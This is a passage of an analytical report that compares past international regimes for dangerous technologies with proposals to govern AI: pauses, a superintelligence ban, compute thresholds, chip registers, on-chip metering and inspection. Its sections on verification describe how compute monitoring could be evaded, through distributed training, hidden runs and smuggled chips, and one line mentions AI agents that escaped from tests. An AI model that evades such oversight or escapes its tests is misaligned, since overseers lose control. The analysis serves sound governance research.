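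The United States could not easily get that much time by itself either. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a slowdown of a year or two would use all of it. Lifland thinks the world needs many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But based on his own figures, his third step, the agreement with China, seems likely to provide most of the time.

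It is also unclear whether Anthropic gave up anything. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for later stages. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could settle such doubts if they were free to publish what they saw.

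Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei's aim of leading the field so that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that leading also makes competitors hurry, and that spreading the best practices doesn't justify this if they are still not good enough.

### A ban on superintelligence

Some people think no pace of development is safe until researchers know how to control the result. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 130,000 people have signed the statement.

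With those conditions, the ban looks more like a moratorium, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether they have been met, so the ban could easily become permanent.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, have drafted the treaty such a ban would need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty sorts new training runs by size:

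| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing AI models, but the coalition would restrict research into better training methods and anything that undermined its monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

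The number 16 makes sense with a little arithmetic. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitored level in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach the prohibited one:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

The prohibited level is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and below what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. At $2 per chip per hour, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million, which many start-ups and universities could afford. The treaty would therefore apply to far more developers than the handful of companies that Belfield's rules cover. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount.

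The researchers acknowledge that their proposal would require the world to forgo useful AI capabilities, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Some of the powers involved could help an authoritarian government, although the researchers think the current race helps one more. They also concede that the political will doesn't exist and that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies.

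Supporters of a ban note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. They oppose an inspection agency because, they argue, an inspector can only certify what somebody knows how to make safe. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a licence for one could not show that it was safe.

This is their main disagreement with Amodei. He believes careful companies can solve the problem as they go, by studying each generation of models, while they believe the first serious failure may be impossible to correct. If they are right, even an excellent regulator would fail, because regulators normally improve oversight by learning from accidents. But if the danger is much smaller, or researchers can solve the problem within a few years, the treaty would sacrifice a great deal of medical progress and prosperity for little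 gain. Neither side can prove its estimate, and the treaty would keep researchers from studying new and more capable models.

The strongest practical objection to a ban is that it has to hold everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause.

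### Checking a large training run

Belfield's agency, an agreed pace and a ban all need some way to tell who is training what. The usual suggestion is to count computation. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield's rules would begin, is a useful example. Suppose a developer wants to finish it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

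10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $900 million. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. Suppliers would notice the order and the electricity company the demand, and satellites could detect the building and its waste heat.

A data centre of that size would be hard to hide, but a company could more easily hide a training run inside a known data centre. A company with 290,000 chips could do the same run on a tenth of them while the rest served customers. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

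*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware-related methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table lists the main methods, plus inspection.

| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now, but misses companies with their own data centres |
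| Power and heat measurements | That a large computing site exists and is busy | Usable now for rough detection |
| Software that classifies activity | Whether chips are training a model | Works when customers cooperate; untested against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Possible soon, but companies would have to compare notes |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the chips and monitoring equipment are in place | No international body does this for AI |
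| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | Needs years of research |

Power readings can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published their false-alarm rate. Classification software does better, identifying AI training with 95% accuracy in tests across ten types of model, but the users of the computers tested weren't trying to evade detection.

Inspection would start from a register of chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin one: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and four large buyers. Auditors would then visit sites and check that randomly chosen chips were where the register placed them. If a country had a million registered chips and had secretly moved 29,000 of them, a check of just 100 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

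1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same method works much less well for MIRI's treaty. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, and auditors would have to check more than 10,000 chips to have the same chance of catching it. Random checks also can't find chips that were never registered. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for more than twenty runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

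Chips could help by reporting their location. An auditor would send a chip a coded message that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 km away.

On-chip metering would go further by counting the operations a chip performs. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip hold an allowance that falls with each calculation, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. These circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another design, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. Today's chips already count their operations to help find faults, but their owners can interfere with the counters.

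Hardware that measures computing use could also limit it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "pause button". Chips would halt after a fixed number of operations, or work only with a licence that the authorities could decline to renew. Whoever controlled the button would have great power over other countries' economies, which gives those countries a good reason to refuse the chips.

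Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because no chip could resist every attack by a government. Even so, by one estimate he cites, development would take 18 months to 4 years, and the new chips would take another 4 years to become common. A programme that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a treaty would have to rely mainly on records, power readings and in-person inspections of data centres. Scher and colleagues accept this and would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

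### Why counting computation may stop working

Three trends make the amount of computation a poorer guide to danger.

Better algorithms are already making Europe's threshold out of date, because developers need less computation than they did to reach a given capability. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 29,000 chips would take about 1,100 after three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one with less computation, whereas Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they keep covering only the few largest training runs. Each approach suits a different goal. A rising threshold follows the frontier and spares small companies, but it gradually lets everyone build what was once dangerous. Keeping a particular capability out of reach requires a falling threshold, which must cover more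 people every year.

A developer can use distributed training to split a run among several sites or cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it. This is slower because the sites must keep exchanging results, but engineers are reducing the delay. Cloud companies could detect much of this by pooling their records, but they have commercial reasons not to.

Companies now improve models a great deal after pretraining by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. They also let finished models spend longer on hard problems. A rule that counts only the computation used in pretraining misses both. Monitoring is also harder, because a model practising tasks looks much like a model serving customers. This is a difficulty for Scher and colleagues' system, whose first step is to distinguish training from ordinary use.

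A company might gain more by running thousands of copies of an existing model as automated researchers than by starting a larger training run. Lifland's group would therefore limit the computation that companies use for any kind of AI research. This would cover more of the danger than limiting training runs alone, but an inspector would have to decide what counts as research.

For the next few years, measuring how much computation developers use should still identify most of those worth inspecting. It is less suited to proving that nobody has broken a ban, because that requires finding small and clever projects as well as large ones.

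### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Much of the thinking behind these proposals borrows from nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear policy and lists the usual objections to the analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private organisations do much of the work, and experts disagree about the risks.

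The difference in materials matters most for inspection. Enriched uranium is scarce, and a thief who takes some leaves less behind, so the IAEA can look for diversion by keeping accounts. Someone who steals an AI model takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so stocktaking would not reveal the theft. Inspectors can apply nuclear methods to chips, which are scarce physical objects, but once a model exists they can only check how well its owner guards it. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security likely to stop organised criminals or a dishonest employee.

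AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. In 1946 the American government owned its bombs, its enriched uranium and the plants that made it, and could offer to hand them over, whereas the most capable AI models belong to companies with shareholders and trade secrets. In this respect chemical weapons inspectors, who visit private factories, are a better precedent than nuclear inspectors. Private ownership is an obstacle to international control, but it can also help, because a government can license a company and employees can sign public statements that officials in a secret weapons programme could not.

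Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons but still finds the comparison useful, because researchers can learn even from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos. He concludes that companies should not postpone safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, hoping that secrecy will hold off rivals. Anthropic's decision to delay training while it improves security suggests that it takes theft seriously, but if Ord is right, security alone won't preserve a lead for long.

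Other researchers disagree about what should replace a race. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence and suggest that rival powers could restrain each other by threatening to disable any project aimed at dominance through superintelligence. This approach would need no treaty or inspectors, but a government would have to judge quickly and correctly what a rival's data centre was doing, and a mistake could start a war.

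The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is the precedent most relevant to the AI proposals. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep the bomb from others. China would probably see Belfield's chips agreement and allied project, run by the United States and its friends, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least give China a way to get chips again, which the current export controls don't. MIRI's treaty offers China an equal seat from the start, but it would require the United States to give up a lead that its government is determined to keep.

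## What the cases have in common and why coordination is hard

The table gives short answers to the five questions for the five older cases and the three from AI.

| Case | What was controlled | Who took part | How compliance was checked | What happened to violators | What became of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | Nearly every state; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left | Accounts, seals, cameras, inspectors | Sanctions when the great powers agreed | About 30 countries run reactors; nine have bombs |
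| Chemical and biological weapons | Chemicals and germs meant for weapons | Nearly every state | Inspectors for chemicals; none for germs | Syria lost its vote; the Soviet Union paid no penalty | Civilian industry grew; declared chemical stockpiles are gone |
| Genetic engineering | Experiments, and later DNA orders | Publicly funded laboratories, plus volunteers | University committees and grant reviewers | Loss of grants; prison in one case | A large industry under looser rules |
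| Civil aviation | Aircraft, airlines and pilots | 193 states | National regulators, which ICAO audits | Grounding or loss of routes | Far safer flying |
| Export controls | Sales of listed goods | Supplier countries | Licences and investigations | Prosecutions and trade bans | Slower spread, except for encryption |
| US and EU rules for AI | The largest models | A few developers, some by promise only | Company reports and outside evaluators | Lawsuits and inquiries, but no EU fine by early December 2026 | Rapid progress |
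| Agreements on AI between states | Very little that is binding | Shifting groups, often without the US and China | Nobody checks | No penalties | No visible effect yet |
| Proposals for an AI agency, pace or ban | Training runs and chips | Nobody yet | Inspection and chip registers, if adopted | Loss of chips, in one plan | Untested |

Penalties are the weakest part of most of these arrangements. Where they worked, the party imposing them usually had something the violator wanted and could withhold it without anyone else's approval. For example, the US aviation regulator could refuse Mexican airlines new routes, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could cut off a grant. The UN Security Council is far more powerful than either, but any of its five permanent members can veto a penalty.

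### Defining and measuring the danger

Nuclear inspectors can look for a specific material, such as plutonium, and their agency can state in kilograms how much of it matters. American officials who wanted to supervise risky pathogen research had to define a type of experiment instead, and their 2017 definition covered only a handful of projects.

AI is closer to pathogen research in this respect. Just Security contrasts the specific materials and processes of nuclear energy with AI, an "amorphous" term for a very wide range of applications. Regulators measure computing power instead, which is only a rough guide to danger.

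Even the harm from AI is hard to count. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from a database built largely on news reports, so they rise with press coverage as well as with harm. Aviation regulators can divide fatal accidents by flights to get an accident rate, but nobody has a reliable count of either AI incidents or AI use.

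### Free riders

Suppose ten countries could each reduce a shared danger. A country that complies loses 4, and its compliance gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If only one country complies, it gains 1 and loses 4, for a net loss of 3. If all ten comply, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6.

All ten countries would be better off if they all complied, but each gains most when the others comply and it doesn't. When nine comply, the tenth gains 9 by not complying and only 6 by complying. Complying leaves a country 3 worse off however many others do it, so if every country follows its own interest, none will comply.

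Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5.

| Countries already in | Result of staying out | Result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| 7 | 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| 9 | 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

Once seven countries have joined, the remaining three are better off joining too, and when they do, there is nobody left to penalise. Reaching seven is hard because countries that join earlier are worse off for it. A treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so that no country is bound by it before the penalties are strong enough to bring in the rest.

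The example leaves out retaliation by outsiders. If each outsider can also reduce each member's payoff by 0.5, joining is worthwhile only once eight countries are in. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. They also had volunteers play a game of this kind. Groups tried to tie trade to the common good more often when any one player could do so than when it required a large enough majority, but they were less likely to coordinate successfully and did worse overall.

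The Chemical Weapons Convention works a little like the example, since countries outside it lose some of their trade in chemicals. With DNA orders, the incentive is reversed, since companies that are careless about screening save money.

Penalties also have to be politically workable. Barrett (2008) says in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must at once attract broad participation, make its members comply and require large cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 failed on all three. Canada, for instance, had promised to emit 6% less than in 1990, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above that target.

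Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against the tariffs the United States imposed on imported steel in 2002. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

A treaty that requires almost nothing can easily get full membership and perfect compliance. The original UN climate convention was such a treaty, and most recent AI declarations require nearly as little.

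### How the Montreal Protocol beat free riding

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to have solved this problem. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam.

The treaty banned trade in CFCs between members and outsiders. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank, until staying out made little commercial sense, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains.

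Trade limits alone did not persuade poorer countries to join. India, which was planning to expand its CFC production, at first refused. The treaty gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund through which rich countries paid much of the cost of complying. India joined in 1992.

Industry also changed sides. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* recounts that DuPont, a leading CFC producer, told the US Congress in 1987 that the science was not conclusive. In March 1988 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty had made chemical companies confident that the market for replacements would grow, and DuPont was well placed to sell them.

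All 197 eligible states and the European Union have joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out more than 99% of the chemicals it controls. CFCs also warm the climate, and Barrett cites research finding that the protocol cut greenhouse gases four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

Members have also extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, replacement chemicals that do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The US Senate approved that amendment in 2022 with broad bipartisan support, according to Rabe (2026). American climate policy has since turned hostile to such efforts. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* predicts that any American shocks to the system will be "significant but not fatal".

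### Catching illegal CFC-11

Someone did eventually cheat, on a large scale. Countries had reported that CFC production ended by 2010, so the amount of CFC-11 in the air should have started to fall faster. Instead, by 2013 it was falling more slowly. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, describes how scientists traced the cause:

1. They measured CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. From the yearly change and the rate at which the gas breaks down, they calculated that emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000.
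2. Two stations in eastern Asia picked up plumes of polluted air. Using wind records, researchers traced much of the increase to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.
3. They checked two related chemicals. Factories make CFC-11 from one and usually produce the other alongside it. Emissions of both had followed a similar pattern, which pointed to new production.

Scientists announced the rise in emissions in 2018. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the findings led the Chinese government to crack down on production. By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen from about 15,000 tonnes a year to 5,000, and the world total was back to about 52,000.

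NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* has a fair title. The treaty passed that test, but slowly, with five years between the first odd readings and the announcement. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the drop in CFC-11 emissions, give or take 30 percentage points, and nobody has found the remaining sources because the monitoring stations don't cover every region. According to the University of Bristol, members then took steps to expand the monitoring. The illegal production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foams and other products, which will leak for years.

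### Why the ozone treaty is hard to copy

Governments could ban CFCs without giving up refrigeration or insulation because other gases could do the same job, and people didn't care which one was used. But a government that wants a nuclear bomb has no substitute for enriched uranium, and one that wants the power advanced AI might bring has no substitute for the AI.

The harm from ozone depletion was also unusually easy to agree on. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger people could understand (skin cancer), a strong scientific consensus, and benefits so large that some influential countries had reason to act alone. Researchers cited in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* call a problem "benign" when all parties want the same thing, and increasingly "malign" as their interests diverge. Ozone depletion was a fairly benign problem, while military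 technology is a malign one because a country that holds back may become weaker than a rival that doesn't.

CFCs also mix into air that anyone can sample, so detecting the breach didn't require inspectors to enter a Chinese factory, whereas an AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

The harm one free rider can do also differs. In the example, nine compliant countries out of ten still produce nine-tenths of the benefit. If the danger is an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody can control, the tenth country could wipe out everyone's benefit, so a coalition that is good enough to protect the ozone layer might be useless.

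### Secrecy

Airlines can share their near misses because a competitor can do little harm with the information, but Iran's government argued that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more intrusive checks when they think the danger is greater. That may be true of a danger they share, such as an accident, but governments that see each other as the danger have more reason to keep inspectors out.

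AI has some of both problems. Developers could share reports of agents that escaped from tests with little to lose beyond embarrassment. But an inspector who can copy a model's weights, or learn how a company trains it, could give a rival years of work. Wasil and colleagues therefore consider equipment that would alert an international authority to unauthorised activity.

### Companies that know more and can move

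Boeing knew far more about the 737 MAX than its regulator did, but it couldn't escape regulation by moving, because its customers wanted to fly to the United States and Europe. The Genetics Institute, a gene-splicing laboratory, could move more easily, and it withdrew from the town of Somerville when the town was close to adopting rules.

AI companies have an even larger lead in expertise. About 70% of new AI PhDs go to industry, compared with around 20% two decades ago, according to Just Security. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Companies can also train models in another country's data centres.

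Companies can't move their customers, so a government with a big market can attach its rules to sales, as the European Union does. Small countries don't have that option. According to Just Security, those most able to regulate AI are the least interested in doing so, and those who most want regulation have the least power. It adds that international organisations are designed for governments and often resist including companies.

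### Regulatory capture

Companies that ask for regulation aren't necessarily trying to weaken it. Chemical manufacturers lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends foreign inspectors into their factories. Anthropic also asked for binding rules, but then circulated a draft bill that critics considered weaker than one already before Congress.

The chemical industry and Anthropic both had commercial motives, so motive doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Governments wrote the chemical treaty with advice from industry, and an independent body carries out the inspections, whereas Anthropic wrote its own draft. Whether a company supports a rule is therefore less informative than whether it also drafts the text or picks the tester. Boeing's own employees checked much of its aircraft, and under the White House accord AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

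### Small budgets

The chemical weapons inspectorate employs about 500 people, while the biological weapons treaty has a staff of four. More money would help the inspectorate much more, because its inspectors already have the right to enter factories and a tight budget limits how many they visit. The biological treaty's staff have no right to enter laboratories, and hiring 400 more people would not change that.

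Governments underfund inspection even though it is cheap, partly because they can free ride on each other's spending. Every member government benefits when inspectors visit a suspicious factory, regardless of who paid for the visit.

Besides money, the nature of the work can make recruiting difficult. Wasil and colleagues quote the American advisers of 1946, who warned that a job with only "a negative and policing function" would not attract talented people. They suggest that an AI agency may also need to offer constructive work. This recruiting problem is a serious argument for letting one body both promote and police a technology.

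### Rules that fall behind

The NIH could revise its gene-splicing guidelines repeatedly as evidence came in, whereas a single government can keep a new technology off the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every party. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority adjust a computing threshold for all parties, but apply rules on a new activity only to countries that ratify them.

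Revising rules quickly risks weakening them. The NIH's revisions mostly loosened its rules, and companies will press hardest for changes like these. Wasil and colleagues therefore want staff with strong technical skills who can judge whether a breakthrough calls for tighter rules or makes inspection easier.

### What 224 studies found

Case studies can explain how a treaty worked or failed, but not how often treaties work. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to find out in a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, as Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier says in Nautilus'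 *Do International Treaties Work?*.

The team had published its plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, including comparisons by policy area and type of enforcement. This made it harder to search for striking comparisons afterwards. To combine outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

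Poirier and Hoffman found, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to do better.

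Trade treaties worked even without formal enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg's account of trade suggests this is because trading partners can punish each other directly by raising tariffs. By contrast, a country that pollutes the air or neglects a shared danger harms everyone a little, which gives no particular country a reason to respond.

The review has several limits:

- **Finding no effect.** Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may simply not have been studied well enough to show a benefit.
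- **The measure.** A z-statistic shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and says little about how large it is. A small effect in a huge sample can score higher than a large one in a small sample.
- **Coverage.** The review left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow.
- **Mixed categories.** "Oversight" can mean a committee that reads reports on children's rights or a team that measures plutonium. An average across such different things is a poor guide to either.

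A deeper problem, also seen with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is that countries choose which treaties to join. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) studied countries that committed, under the International Monetary Fund's treaty, not to restrict certain payments. She concluded that the commitment itself had little effect, because these countries were already inclined to comply. A reply in the same journal, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), compared more closely matched countries and found a substantial effect. This disagreement among specialists over one well-documented rule is a reason for some caution about an average over 53 treaties.

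Selection could also explain the timing of treaty effects in the Hoffman review. Studies found the largest effects around signing, smaller ones at ratification and none when treaties took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

### Whether inspection is enough

The review seems to contradict Wasil and colleagues, whose first lesson from five security agreements is that verification is essential. They credit inspections for much of what the nuclear and chemical agreements achieved, and blame the lack of inspections for the failure to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme.

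The cases suggest that a regime needs enforcement as well as inspection, since detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. North Korea's violation was known years before its first nuclear test, but nobody stopped it. Good measurements of CFC-11 did lead to action, because the Chinese government had more to lose by protecting a few foam makers than by closing them down. Wasil and colleagues recognise the problem of enforcement and ask what an AI body should be able to do without the Security Council.

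The paper's evidence for some oversight powers is thinner than it implies. It lists challenge inspections among the tools that made the Chemical Weapons Convention effective, yet no member state has ever requested one.

Two of their other lessons concern who joins. Agreements often offer members benefits, such as help with peaceful chemistry, and they give extra seats to advanced countries while reserving others by region. Offering benefits can backfire, as India's 1974 nuclear test showed. Extra seats for advanced countries are probably unavoidable for AI, since neither the United States nor China would be likely to join an agreement that gave them no special weight.

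They also see a case for a deal between those two alone. The START treaties avoided the deadlock of large forums, which fits the review's finding about small groups. But a two-party treaty depends on a single relationship. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023 over Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could fully verify that the other was doing so.

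### Does the record favour shaping over preventing?

The older cases are not a random sample. People study nuclear energy and aviation because those technologies became important and gave rise to large agencies that kept archives. A technology that governments stopped early leaves much less to study. Many countries ban human cloning, for example, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Prevention may have worked, or perhaps few people wanted clones, but the case seldom appears in such comparisons because so little happened.

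No one knows what would have happened without the institutions. Better engines and cautious insurers might have been enough to make flying much safer, and most armies might have ignored germ weapons as unreliable. Comparisons over time or between similar cases are more convincing than a list of successes, and the best of them support particular tools. Iraq's hidden programme came to light after inspectors gained the right to go anywhere, and CFC-11 emissions fell after scientists exposed them. Neither case shows that shaping a technology works better overall than preventing it.

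Several of the cases, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, combine prevention and shaping. The Montreal Protocol, the most successful treaty discussed here, banned a group of chemicals but let the refrigeration industry use others. Prevention has worked best where few people needed the banned technology and it was easy to tell apart from useful related ones. Shaping has the stronger record for technologies with wide benefits and accidents small enough to learn from. None of the five older cases involved a ban on a whole technology that millions of people already used, so they don't show whether such a ban would fail or how badly.

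The record is weakest on rare catastrophes. None of the five older technologies has caused a global disaster since governments began to supervise it, which is reassuring but proves little. Suppose each had carried a 10% chance of one, independently of the others. All five would still have avoided it 59% of the time:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

To rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, a researcher would need 29 such technologies, all without a disaster.
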